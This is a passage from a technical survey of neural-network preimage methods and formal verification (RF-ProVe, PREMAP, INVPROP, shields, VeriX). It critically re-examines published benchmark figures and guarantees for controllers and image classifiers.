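| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 0.765 | 0.27% | 2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 0.768 | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 0.751 | 0% | 85 |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 0.765 | 0.5% | 12 |
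| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 0.756 | 0.3% | 59 |
| Formation flight | PREMAP | 1,002 | 0.787 | 0% | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 0.850 | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 0.901 | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe's advantage is clearest on formation flight, where it was the only method to reach the target. It used about a seventh as many regions as PREMAP and a tenth of the time. ε-ProVe had memory problems there.

The text is less reliable than the table. It describes RF-ProVe as 20 times faster than PREMAP on VCAS, but the times in the table, 12.8 and 0.3 seconds, differ by a factor of about 43. It also states that RF-ProVe was faster than existing methods on every task, but ε-ProVe was faster on the cart and pole and on the lunar lander.

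An iteration limit may have held down PREMAP's result on formation flight. Zhang and colleagues limited PREMAP to 1,000 iterations in their own tests, and the total of 1,002 polytopes here suggests a similar limit. They reached their target coverage of 0.75 on the same domain with 677 polytopes in 590 seconds. Going by these two results, another 325 polytopes added less than four percentage points. At that rate, PREMAP would need about 1,000 more to reach 0.90, and progress usually slows as coverage rises.

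The comparison also leaves out PREMAP2. Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 reaches a coverage of 0.96 in 0.8 seconds on VCAS, so a provable method can come close to RF-ProVe's speed on this task, though the two methods were run on different hardware. But on formation flight, PREMAP2 with neuron splits stayed far below the target, even on a smaller domain.

To measure the effect of the new samples in step 4, Marzari and colleagues also ran RF-ProVe without this step, accepting every leaf that looked pure.

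| Task | Without new samples: boxes | Errors | Seconds | With new samples: boxes | Errors | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 19 | 0.39% | 2.6 | 22 | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar lander | 190 | 3.54% | 20 | 42 | 0.3% | 59 |
| Formation flight | 308 | 3.43% | 39 | 136 | 0.3% | 66 |

On the last two tasks, the new samples reduced errors to less than a tenth of their previous level. They also reduced the number of boxes, probably because small leaves with few training points often fail the test. But the difference was small on the cart and pole, and that result contradicts the statement in the text that errors fell from more than 3% on every task.

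In a further test on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, coverage stayed above 0.75 and errors stayed below the permitted 5%. The number of inputs can still matter, though. For example, suppose a network adds up 30 inputs between −1 and 1, and the property is that the sum is positive. A box from a five-level tree restricts at most five inputs. Even if these five are all close to 1, the other 25 add up to less than −5 about 4% of the time, so no such box meets an error limit of 0.5%. RF-ProVe would almost certainly return nothing, whereas linear relaxation would immediately give the exact answer, a single inequality.

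### Whether the guarantees hold

The formula for n applies to a single box chosen before its test points are drawn. RF-ProVe departs from this in two ways.

First, it tests many boxes but sets δ for each one separately. If it tested 136 boxes that were all slightly too impure, each would have about a 0.1% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passed would be about 13%. Dividing δ by the number of boxes tested solves this with relatively few extra points, because n grows only with the logarithm of that number. For 32,000 boxes, an extreme case that Marzari and colleagues consider, each box would need 3,448 points instead of 1,379. ε-ProVe already makes a similar correction. Its formula counts only the boxes it returns, when it should count every box it tests. Even so, 3,500 points per box are enough for about 41,600 tests.

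Second, RF-ProVe accepts a leaf with at least n training points without drawing new ones. These points are not an independent test, because training sets the edges of the box so that all of them have the property. Suppose training could choose among 1,000 boxes, each with a true error rate of 0.5% and 1,379 training points. On average, one of these boxes would show no errors in its training points by chance, and training favours such a box. With 20,000 training points, at most 14 leaves of a tree can be this large, but they may make up most of the covered volume. Drawing new points for every box would remove the problem.

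Overlaps between boxes can also raise the total share of errors. The proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they were disjoint, but RF-ProVe lets them overlap. For example, four boxes in the plane could share the same correct core, each with a strip of wrong inputs on a different side. If each strip makes up 0.5% of its box, every box meets the limit, but the union contains about 2% errors. With eight inputs, there could be 16 such boxes, and their union would contain about 7% errors.

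The reported results may still be correct. The measured error shares were at most 0.3%, below the 0.5% limit. A final check on new points from the whole union would address all three problems. If 0.3% of about 12,000 such points were wrong, the check would confirm the 0.5% limit with 99.9% confidence.

The coverage theorem is much further from the experiments. It assumes that the preimage consists of boxes whose sides are all at least k times a grid step ξ. Fitting such a box to the grid can lose up to one step at each end of every side, so at least (k − 2)/k of each side remains. With N inputs, the guaranteed coverage is therefore

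((k − 2)/k)ᴺ

For k = 20, this is 0.81 with two inputs, 0.43 with eight and 0.04 with 30. The assumption fails for the running network, because no finite set of boxes can exactly fill a region with sloping sides.

The theorem also requires enough training points to put about n in every grid cell. Five-level trees correspond to a grid step of 1/32, so eight inputs would require about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ training points, but the experiments used 20,000.

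ε-ProVe has a similar theorem, which requires R to be greater than 1 − εᵈ, where ε is the smallest side length and d the number of inputs. For R = 0.995 and the five inputs of ACAS Xu, the smallest side would have to be more than 0.346 of the domain's length. But the theorem only guarantees anything if the preimage's boxes are at least three times as long, which would make them longer than the domain.

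The published coverages are therefore estimates from random samples, as they are for PREMAP. These estimates are good evidence, since the standard error for a coverage of 0.90 is about 0.004 if half of the 10,000 sample points lie in the preimage. RF-ProVe stops as soon as its estimate reaches the target, so the true coverage may be slightly lower than the estimate.

### When a small share of errors matters

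An error share of 0.3% means that 0.3% of inputs drawn uniformly at random from the regions do not produce the given output. Inputs in use are rarely spread evenly over a region, so the error rate in use can be higher. For example, a controller that balances a pole keeps switching between left and right, so it may spend much of its time near the boundary between the two actions, where the errors in accepted boxes usually lie.

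An adversary can search for the errors, and when a network has many inputs, even rare errors have to be close to most points. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) derives this for random noise from a geometric inequality. If 0.5% of the noisy versions of an image lead to an error, at least half of the versions lie within 2.6 standard deviations of a version that does. In an image with 784 pixels, the noise moves the image by about 28 standard deviations, so an adversary needs a much smaller change. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere, for any model. With only a few inputs, the effect is weak, because all the errors can be in one corner, far from most of the box.

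A provable method may return too small a region to be useful. In the hard traffic-sign cases with convolutional networks, PREMAP2's average coverage was only 69%. A user who only needs a map of where a network behaves badly may prefer one that covers 90% with a few errors. Approximate regions can also be enough for training, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate enumeration for this purpose.

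A method can also combine sampling with proof. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses regression trees built from samples to find safe and unsafe regions, then computes a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. One could similarly pass RF-ProVe's boxes to a decision procedure. In the running network, a solver might return the counterexample (0, 0.01) for the box whose upper edge is at x2 = 0.05. Lowering the edge to x2 = 0 would then give a box that the solver can prove, but would reduce coverage by three percentage points. Checking the boxes for formation flight would take 136 queries, plus more for each box that fails.

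## How input conditions help verification

Input conditions derived from the network can help a verifier, though they are not strictly necessary because it starts from a given set of inputs. They can break a hard proof into easier ones, show how often a property holds and narrow the search for a counterexample. They can also locate the inputs on which a trained network fails, so that its developers can retrain it on those inputs.

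### Splitting a proof at a hidden layer

Gopinath and colleagues prove that A implies B by proving that A implies a layer pattern and that the pattern implies B. For the first proof, the solver needs only the layers up to the one the pattern describes. The second proof does not involve A, so they can reuse it for any other property with the same B.

In the running network, let A be the lower right quarter of the square, let B be the property y1 > y2, and take the pattern "v21 on, v22 off". The proof by hand showed that every input in A follows this pattern. Given the pattern, y1 − y2 equals 2·v21, which is positive. The split would fail with the pattern "v11 on, v12 off", because (1, 0) lies in A and has v12 on. A would still imply B, so the failure would show only that the pattern does not cover all of A.

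Gopinath and colleagues tested the idea on three properties of an ACAS Xu network, each requiring the advisory "clear of conflict" throughout a region of encounters. Property 1 covers distant, fast intruders within a narrow range of headings. Property 2 covers a narrower range of headings but many more distances and speeds. Property 3 covers very distant, slow intruders at any angle. Of the patterns the decision trees produced, the same layer 5 pattern covered the most training inputs in all three regions.

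| Property | Training inputs in the region that follow the pattern | Reluplex alone | Reluplex with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For property 1, Reluplex took 5 minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern implies "clear of conflict" and 2 minutes to prove that the region implies the pattern. Learning the decision trees took another 4.5 minutes, bringing the total to 11.5 minutes, still much less than 31 minutes.

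In the other two regions, many training inputs do not follow the pattern, so being in the region does not guarantee that an input follows it. Gopinath and colleagues divided these regions instead. For each training input that follows the pattern, they recorded the states of all neurons up to layer 5, which gives a closed pattern. They then used Reluplex to check in parallel that inputs in the region following these closed patterns receive the right advisory. To cover the rest, they placed a box inside the region of each closed pattern, divided everything outside the boxes into parts, and checked those in parallel too.

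The times for properties 2 and 3 are therefore elapsed times. If the two stages ran one after the other, the proofs took at least 3 hours 10 minutes and about 1 hour 36 minutes, respectively. The total computing time is unknown, because the paper does not give the number of jobs or their combined running time. If all eight of the server's cores were busy throughout, the proofs would have used about 25 and 13 core-hours. For property 3, that would be more than the direct proof needed, assuming that Reluplex ran on a single core for 5 hours.

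The experiment also lacks a comparison with cutting the region into boxes and checking them in parallel without patterns, so it is unclear how much the patterns contributed to the results for properties 2 and 3. Property 1 is the only real test of the splitting rule, and it is a single case with a solver from 2017. Today's solvers are much faster, so the rule may save less time with them.

### Proving that most inputs have a property

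An ordinary verifier rejects a property that fails anywhere in a region, whether it fails on half of the inputs or on one in a million. A proportion guarantee is more informative because it gives a minimum share p of the region's volume on which the property holds. Zhang and colleagues derive such guarantees from the under-approximations of the preimage that PREMAP computes with linear bounds. The volume of an under-approximation is a lower limit on the volume of the preimage.

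In the running example, one split on v12 gives an under-approximation with an area of 1.536, which proves that y1 > y2 holds on at least 38% of the square. The true share is 42.9%. One split on v11 gives an over-approximation with an area of 1.96, or 49% of the square, which proves that the share is below 50%. Over-approximations can refute a claimed minimum share in this way, but they are unsound for confirming one. Treating the 49% as a lower bound, for example, would wrongly confirm that y1 > y2 holds on at least 45% of the square.

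The algorithm computes a first under-approximation and returns "true" if its volume is at least p times the volume of the region. Otherwise, it splits the region further and tries again, returning "unknown" if it reaches an iteration limit. If the region is a general polytope, the algorithm works in a box around it and adds the polytope's inequalities to the output property.

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm with p = 0.9 on three scenarios in which the correct action is known.

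| Task | Scenario | Correct action | Share covered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | own aircraft climbing, intruder below and descending | clear of conflict | 90.8% | 5.6 |
| Cart and pole | cart moving right, pole tilted slightly right and swinging left | push left | 90.0% | 12.1 |
| Lunar lander | lander descending fast and drifting right | fire main engine | 90.0% | 429 |

The strength of these guarantees depends on how the algorithm computes volumes. Zhang and colleagues state that sampling only guides PREMAP's search and leaves its guarantees exact. This is true for containment, which the linear bounds guarantee, but a proportion guarantee also depends on a volume, which the published algorithm gets from a function called EstimateVolume. A "true" result is certain only if this function never overestimates, and it is statistical if the function samples.

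The difference matters most when the result is close to the threshold, as with the cart and pole. With 10,000 sample points, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points. Polytopes that cover only 89.7% of the region would pass about one time in six, and more often if the algorithm repeats the test after every split.

Computing the volumes exactly would remove this doubt. Because the polytopes do not overlap, one can compute each volume separately and add them, which should be feasible for the three to eight inputs in these tasks. A user who is satisfied with a statistical guarantee does not need polytopes. If the network takes the correct action on 91% of 10,000 random inputs from the region, the true share is above 90% with more than 99.9% confidence. In that case, PREMAP adds a list of regions in which the action is provably correct.

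Zhang and colleagues also claim that the algorithm is complete if it splits on neurons. Once it has split every undecided neuron, the approximation should be exact, so if the volume is still too small, the property is false. This requires each split to follow the neuron's actual boundary, which PREMAP's planes do not always do in later layers. When the algorithm splits on inputs instead, Zhang and colleagues claim only that its "true" results are correct.

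A preimage adds to a yes-or-no answer by identifying the inputs for which a property holds. On one cart-and-pole domain, the verifier α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to find that the property does not hold everywhere. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the preimage.

For an MNIST image whose pixels could each change by 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP reported 100% coverage with two polytopes after 3 seconds. However, this coverage is estimated from random samples, which can easily miss a few misclassified images in 784 dimensions. Proving robustness would also require checking that the linear bounds are positive everywhere in both parts of the domain.

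### Finding the states that lead to a collision

A network that controls a vehicle reads the vehicle's state, such as its position and velocity, and returns an action. The vehicle's physics then determines the next state. Backward reachability analysis finds the earlier states that lead to a given set of unsafe states, such as collisions. If the physics is linear, one can combine it with the controller into a single ReLU network that maps each state to the next one. The preimage of the unsafe set under this network is the set of states that lead to an unsafe state one step later. The preimage under ten chained copies of the network is the set of states that lead to one after ten steps.

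The analysis requires an over-approximation, because an under-approximation might leave out some dangerous states. To avoid a collision at each of the next ten steps, the vehicle must start outside all ten over-approximations.

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* applies INVPROP to a vehicle described by its position and velocity. The unsafe set contains positions from 4.5 to 5 with velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. It therefore covers a vehicle that stops or moves slowly at those positions, but not one that hits an obstacle there at a higher speed.

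In this example, a simple box is a poor description of the states that reach the unsafe set, even without a controller. Suppose the vehicle coasts, so each step adds its velocity v to its position p. The states that reach the unsafe set after t steps satisfy 4.5 ≤ p + t·v ≤ 5, with v still between −0.25 and 0.25. They form a slanted parallelogram whose area is always 0.25. The smallest box around it has an area of 0.25·(1 + t), so after ten steps the box is 11 times as large as the parallelogram. Kotha and colleagues used inequalities in 40 evenly spaced directions, which can follow slanted sides.

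They also had to carry the old state through the controller's ReLU layers, because the next state depends on it. A ReLU would set negative values to zero, so they subtract a lower bound M before the ReLU and add it back afterwards: y = max(0, y − M) + M. The neuron is then always on and needs no relaxation. The alternative, max(0, y) − max(0, −y), would add two neurons that the bounds may not fix as on or off.

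For ten steps, INVPROP works with the whole chain of networks and keeps the original unsafe set as the target. Going back one step at a time would be simpler, but errors would build up because each step would start from the enlarged set that the previous one produced. INVPROP can reuse the bounds for shorter chains because they remain valid in longer ones.

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, a method from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022). ReBreach-LP's region after ten steps was much larger than INVPROP's, mainly because ReBreach-LP does not use the unsafe set to narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons. They left out DRIP, a newer method that improves on ReBreach-LP, because its implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps. They report that INVPROP was also tighter than DRIP in preliminary tests,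 but give no figures.

In a second test, a quadrotor with six state variables had to avoid an obstacle. Kotha and colleagues enclosed the dangerous positions in a box.

| Method | Parts | Volume of the box | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBreach-LP | 1 | 64 | 12 |
| ReBreach-LP | 15,625 | 0.064 | 662 |
| INVPROP | 1 | 0.0000249 | 214 |

By these figures, INVPROP's box is about 2,570 times smaller than the better of the two ReBreach-LP boxes, but the factor given in the text is 257, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Either way, a smaller box changes the verification result only if the larger one overlaps the quadrotor's starting states.

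All these results assume that the equations of motion are exact and that nothing disturbs the vehicle. They also cover only the moments at which the controller acts, so a fast vehicle could pass through the unsafe set between two steps.

### Narrowing the search for a counterexample

The output constraint can also help prove ordinary robustness properties. To show that a margin is always positive, a verifier can assume the opposite, that some input has a margin of at most 0. This assumption is a constraint on the output, so INVPROP can use it to narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons and the input. If a range becomes empty, there is no counterexample.

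This works well on the box where 0.1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0. Interval arithmetic alone could not prove y1 > y2 there, and the earlier proof had to split on v12. Now suppose the box contains a counterexample, a point where v21 ≤ v22.

1. Interval arithmetic gives v22 ≤ 0.05, so v21 is at most 0.05 too. Since v12 is at most 1, 0.5·v11 is at most 0.05 + 0.2, and v11 is at most 0.5. The counterexample must have x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≥ −0.4, which lowers the limit on v12 to 0.5.
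2. With these ranges, the sum entering v22 is at most −0.05 + 0.05 = 0, so v22 is off and v21 must be off as well. Then 0.5·v11 is at most 0.2·v12, so v11 is at most 0.2. This leaves x1 ≤ 0.2 and x2 ≥ −0.1, and v12 is at most 0.2.
3. The same inequality now gives v11 ≤ 0.08. But v11 is at least 0.1 everywhere in the box, so no counterexample exists.

The proof needs no splits, only repeated narrowing of the ranges. INVPROP follows the same principle with linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals.

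Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four MNIST networks with 50 images each. The table also includes DeepSRGR, a tool from *Improving Neural Network Verification Through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021). DeepSRGR makes the same assumption about the output as INVPROP but uses a linear programming solver.

| Network | DeepSRGR: proved | Average seconds | α,β-CROWN: proved | Average seconds | With INVPROP: proved | Average seconds |
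|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 35 | 781 | 45 | 7.4 | 45 | 6.4 |
| 6 layers of 100 | 31 | 1,689 | 38 | 6.7 | 39 | 8.7 |
| 6 layers of 200 | 31 | 6,178 | 29 | 5.4 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 9 layers of 200 | 36 | 8,960 | 37 | 3.2 | 40 | 1.9 |

INVPROP raised the number of verified images from 149 to 154 out of 200, a small gain over an already strong verifier. Its speed advantage over DeepSRGR is much larger, although DeepSRGR verified one more image on the third network. DeepSRGR's times come from the original paper, so the hardware may differ.

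The largest test used an object detector with 167,000 neurons from the 2023 verification competition. α,β-CROWN proved 348 of its 464 queries within four seconds each without tightening any hidden ranges. Kotha and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with and without INVPROP on the remaining 116. Without INVPROP, it proved 48 of them within five minutes each. With INVPROP, it proved six more and was faster on almost all of the others. The INVPROP runs applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers to limit the computation.

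This benchmark was chosen partly because a counterexample must violate several conditions at once, so assuming that one exists is a strong assumption. For a digit classifier, a counterexample only needs one of the nine other digits to score at least as high as the correct one. Assuming this "or" directly gives the verifier little information, so it works better to rule out the nine digits one at a time.

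### Retraining a safety certificate where it fails

Backward reachability covers a fixed number of steps. To show that a system stays safe indefinitely, one can use a safety certificate, a function V that marks all states with V ≤ 0 as safe. It is valid if every state with V ≤ 0 meets two conditions:

- the state satisfies the safety constraint
- V ≤ 0 still holds one step later, under a fixed backup controller

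By applying the second condition again and again, one can show that the system never leaves the marked set.

For example, suppose a system has one coordinate x, which must stay between −1 and 1. Each step changes x to 2·x − u. The backup controller sets u to 2·x, limited to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. From 0.5, the system stays at 0.5. From 0.6, it moves to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.3, which is unsafe. The certificate V = |x| − 0.5 is valid and marks every state from which the backup controller keeps the system safe. V = |x| − 0.3 is also valid but misses 40% of these states. V = |x| − 0.6 is invalid because any x between 0.55 and 0.6 moves above 0.6 in one step.

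If V, the system's dynamics and the safety constraint are all ReLU networks, the states where a certificate fails form a preimage. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train better certificates:

1. Find boxes that cover most of the failing states, using random decision trees as in RF-ProVe.
2. Draw states from these boxes and keep only those that actually violate one of the conditions.
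3. Retrain V on them, and recompute the boxes at regular intervals.
4. When no new violations turn up for a while, pass V to an exact solver based on mixed-integer linear programming. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and continue.

Errors in the boxes do little harm here because the method checks every state before training on it. Missed violations matter more, but the solver still has to prove the final certificate. Statistical enumeration therefore affects how long training takes and how large the certified region becomes, but the proof does not rely on it.

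The baseline, from *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), searches for violations with gradient-based attacks. These follow the network's slope from a starting state and may miss violations elsewhere. Clement and colleagues measure a certificate by the share of safe states it marks. A state counts as safe if the backup controller avoids violations for 100 simulated steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

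| System | State variables | Attacks: share certified | Seconds | Enumeration: share certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 | 97.4% | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 | 94.6% | 1,287 |
| Racing car | 4 | none | timeout | 61.6% | 1,729 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 | 45.0% | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 | 69.9% | 1,732 |

Apart from the racing car, for which the baseline produced no certificate, only the robot arm's certified region grew much. The pendulum's gained about half a percentage point, more than the standard deviation between runs for either method. The unicycle's gain was smaller than that variation. For the cart and pole, the certified region shrank slightly. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the curved boundary of the failing set, which boxes fit poorly.

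Enumeration reduced the average time in every case, by a factor of two to almost five, but the baseline's times vary widely. For the robot arm, the baseline averaged 7,955 seconds over three runs with a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, so at least one run must have taken more than five hours. That exceeds the stated limit of 150 minutes, so it is unclear whether the timeout for the racing car reflects the same limit as the other results.

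A further test suggests that the boxes themselves are useful. Clement and colleagues replaced them with uniform random sampling and kept everything else the same. For the pendulum, training then took 1,934 iterations on average, compared with 1,563 with the boxes. For the robot arm, it produced no certificate within 5,000 iterations, compared with 2,129 iterations to produce one with the boxes. Violations are probably too rare in six dimensions for uniform sampling to find enough of them.

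The finished certificate can protect a system with an unverified main controller. At each step, a program called a shield predicts the state the main controller's action would lead to. If V ≤ 0 there, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's action. A system that starts in the certified set then stays in it forever.

This guarantee assumes that the prediction equations are correct and that, throughout the certified set, the learned model of the system under the backup controller matches the real system exactly. Even a small error can matter at the edge of the set. In the one-coordinate example, suppose the actuator is 10% weaker than the model assumes, so that u cannot exceed 0.45. Starting from 0.5, which is certified as safe, the system then moves to 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 1.25. Clement and colleagues suggest proving the second condition with a safety margin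 to allow for errors in the learned model, but they did not do so.

They tested the shield on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The certificate uses the car's sideways position, its heading and the free space on either side. The certificate's underlying model treats the free space as constant, although this space changes as the car moves along a track with obstacles. In a physics simulator with disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, they ran each controller on five random arrangements of obstacles. The main controller crashed in all five runs and the backup controller in four. With the shield, the car completed all five runs, and the shield intervened 58% of the time on average.

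The backup controller could not have crashed if the car had started in the certified set and the model had been exact. It crashed four times, so at least one of these conditions failed in the simulation. The shielded car also braked whenever its predicted state left the certified set, which the guarantee does not cover. Without a test of braking alone, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the certificate. Five runs without a crash are weak evidence of reliability, since a car that crashes in 45% of runs would still complete all five about one time in 20.

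Clement and colleagues then used the same certificate on a physical car, on a track not used in training. The car completed one run without obstacles and passed six obstacles in another. These runs show that the shield can work on a real car, but they don't measure how many crashes it prevents, because the paper reports crash counts for the unshielded controllers only in simulation.

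## Input conditions as explanations

A verifier can use a condition that is too complicated for a person to understand. The best MNIST condition that Gopinath and colleagues found uses only 11 linear inequalities to guarantee that the network outputs the digit 6, but each inequality has a coefficient for each of the 784 pixels, for a total of 8,624. A correct condition explains a decision only if it is short and uses quantities that mean something to the reader, such as a distance or a speed. One way to shorten a condition is to give each input a range, which produces a box. Another is to fix a few inputs and let the rest vary.

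### Fitting a box inside a condition

A box gives each input a lowest value l and a highest value h. An inequality such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 holds throughout the box if it holds at the corner where its left side is largest. At that corner, inputs with positive coefficients equal their h and inputs with negative coefficients equal their l. Each inequality on the inputs therefore becomes a single linear inequality in the l and h values. Gopinath and colleagues use linear programming to find the box whose side lengths have the largest sum.

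For the running network, relaxation from (1, −1) gave the triangle x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which has an area of 1. A box fits inside it if h2 ≤ l1 and h1 + h2 ≤ 0, except that the corner (l1, h2) is a tie when h2 = l1. The largest possible sum of side lengths is 2, and only one box reaches it. That box is the bottom edge of the square, where x1 runs from −1 to 1 and x2 is fixed at −1, so it has no area.

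Dingliwal and colleagues maximise the volume instead. In the triangle, this gives a box with x1 from −0.5 to 0.5 and x2 from −1 to −0.5. Its side lengths add up to only 1.5, but its area is 0.5. Volume is the product of the side lengths, so linear programming cannot maximise it directly. A convex solver can maximise the sum of the logarithms of the side lengths, which is concave and is largest for the same box.

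Volume has another advantage when the inputs have different units. An ACAS Xu distance can vary by tens of thousands of feet and an angle by at most 6.28 radians, so distance dominates the sum unless one rescales the inputs. Changing the units multiplies the volume of every box by the same factor, so it doesn't change which box is best.

Gopinath and colleagues also keep each box within the lowest and highest values of the inputs that support its condition. If a condition has only one supporting input, its box is a single point. They computed boxes for the 3,600 ACAS Xu conditions they had proved. These had 5,532 supporting inputs in total, so at least 1,668 conditions had only one.

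### Boxes for aircraft and for digits

In ACAS Xu, each input has a physical meaning, so an expert can judge a box directly. Gopinath and colleagues report that domain experts validated the properties they found this way. One of their examples gives the advisory "clear of conflict" for these encounters:

- distance to the intruder: 31,900 to 37,976 feet
- direction of the intruder: 1.684 to 2.513 radians (96° to 144°) from the aircraft's heading
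- intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's: −2.83 radians (−162°)
- aircraft's speed: 414.3 to 506.86 feet per second
- intruder's speed: 300 feet per second

The intruder is behind and to one side, flying in almost the opposite direction. The two aircraft are passing about 10 km apart, so the advice makes sense.

An expert can confirm that the advice is sensible, but showing that the network gives it throughout the box requires a proof. Gopinath and colleagues also computed boxes for patterns that Reluplex had failed to prove within 12 hours, and they do not say whether this box came from one of them.

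The box is also flat, because it fixes the intruder's heading and speed. In the 20 boxes listed from proved conditions, the intruder's heading is either fixed or varies by only 0.01 radians, so these boxes describe thin slices of the preimage.

For MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues drew the boxes as images. They set every pixel to its lowest value in the box, then to its highest, then to the middle of its range, and then to random values below and above the middle. All of these images satisfy the condition, so the network gives them the same class. For an image of a 1 that the network misclassified as a 2, the box contained many more images with the same error, which developers could use for retraining.

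Gopinath and colleagues also drew boxes for a layer pattern, starting from five random images that satisfy it. These boxes show the same digit in different handwriting, which they take as a sign that layer patterns capture common features. Some of this variety comes from the starting images, but the pattern does group those images together.

A box can miss nearly all of the region where a simple condition holds, as in the earlier example with a sum of 30 inputs. If 784 inputs between −1 and 1 must add up to at most 0, the largest box inside that region covers about one part in 10²³⁶ of it.

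### Fixing as few inputs as possible

A minimal assignment is a subset of one input's values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is dropped. Gopinath and colleagues find one by freeing values one at a time and checking each change with a solver. They require the remaining values to imply an activation pattern, which is stricter than implying the output, so the result may include values that aren't needed to guarantee the output.

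For one ACAS Xu input, fixing the distance at 48,608 feet, the direction at −3.14 radians and the relative heading at −2.83 radians guarantees "clear of conflict" at any speed of either aircraft. The intruder is then directly behind, about 15 km away, and flying almost the opposite way. The experts confirmed that this property of the network was valid and previously unknown.

For the input (1, −1) in the running example, fixing x1 = 1 does not guarantee y1 > y2, because the property fails once x2 reaches 3/7. If x2 is fixed at −1 instead, the property holds for every x1 above −1, but the scores tie at x1 = −1. Because the inequality is strict, the minimal assignment on the closed square must keep both values, so it only restates the input. Excluding the point (−1, −1) would reduce the assignment to x2 = −1, the bottom edge that the linear program returned.

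Explanations of this kind are also called abductive explanations. According to *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva first computed them for neural networks in 2019. These early explanations let the free inputs take any value. The networks were small, with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, and were used to tell two digits apart.

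*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) limits how far each free input can move from its original value. This limit strongly affects the explanation. The results below are for the running network and the input (1, 0), with all inputs staying in the square.

| Permitted change | Inputs that must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | none |
| 0.3 to just below 3/7 | x1 or x2, depending on which is freed first |
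| 3/7 to just below 1 | x2 |
| 1 or more | both |

The second row shows that an input can have several minimal explanations. VeriX therefore first tries to free the inputs that least affect the network's confidence, which tends to leave a smaller set of fixed inputs. For MNIST images whose pixels could change by 5% of their range, this order left an average of 181 pixels fixed, compared with 294 for a random order.

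Whenever VeriX fails to free a pixel, the solver's counterexample shows how changing that pixel and those already freed can change the class. A sufficient condition alone does not show this. The counterexamples also explain why VeriX often keeps black background pixels in images of digits. For a 2, some of them have to stay black to rule out a 0 or a 3.

Wu, Li and colleagues' version, VeriX+, uses linear bounds to choose the order in which it tests pixels, and tests groups of pixels together. For a fully connected network that recognises traffic signs, these changes reduced the average explanation from 529 to 334 pixels and the time from 615 to 150 seconds.

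### The contrast with Anchors

Anchors, a widely used method, also looks for parts of an input that are enough to keep the prediction. It treats the network as a black box and estimates from samples how often the prediction stays the same when the other parts change. In the running network, the property would hold in about 71% of random samples with x1 fixed at 1. With x2 fixed at −1, it would hold in every sample, because a random x1 is practically never exactly −1. Sampling would thus accept the short explanation, which is more useful here, although the strict proof rules it out.

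Missed exceptions can matter more in images. Anchors divides an image into segments and keeps some of them. Wu and colleagues tested 100 Anchors explanations for MNIST and 100 for traffic signs by replacing the other segments with parts of other images, 1,000 times per image. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of the MNIST explanations and 15 of the traffic sign explanations.

This test is very demanding, because an explanation that works 99.9% of the time would pass 1,000 independent replacements only about 37% of the time. The comparison with VeriX is also uneven. VeriX guarantees the prediction only if each free pixel changes by at most 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for traffic signs, and inserting parts of another image usually changes pixels much more than that.

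On MNIST, Anchors took 13 seconds and VeriX took 175, but Anchors kept more of the image (495 pixels). A user who wants to know whether the background matters at all may learn more from Anchors, which tests large changes but gives no guarantee. VeriX is more suitable for proving that small changes to certain pixels cannot affect the result.

### Activation patterns as specifications

Specifications for image classifiers usually cover only the close neighbourhoods of labelled examples. Although these neighbourhoods contain infinitely many images, hardly any are real ones. Geng and colleagues found that neighbourhoods in which every pixel can change by 0.2 contain none of the MNIST test images.

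*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* instead uses the patterns of neuron states that most training images of a class have in common. When a smaller share of images has to agree on a neuron's state, the pattern fixes more neurons, but fewer images then follow it, as the results for the digit 1 show.

| Required share of training images | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Other test images that follow it |
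|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
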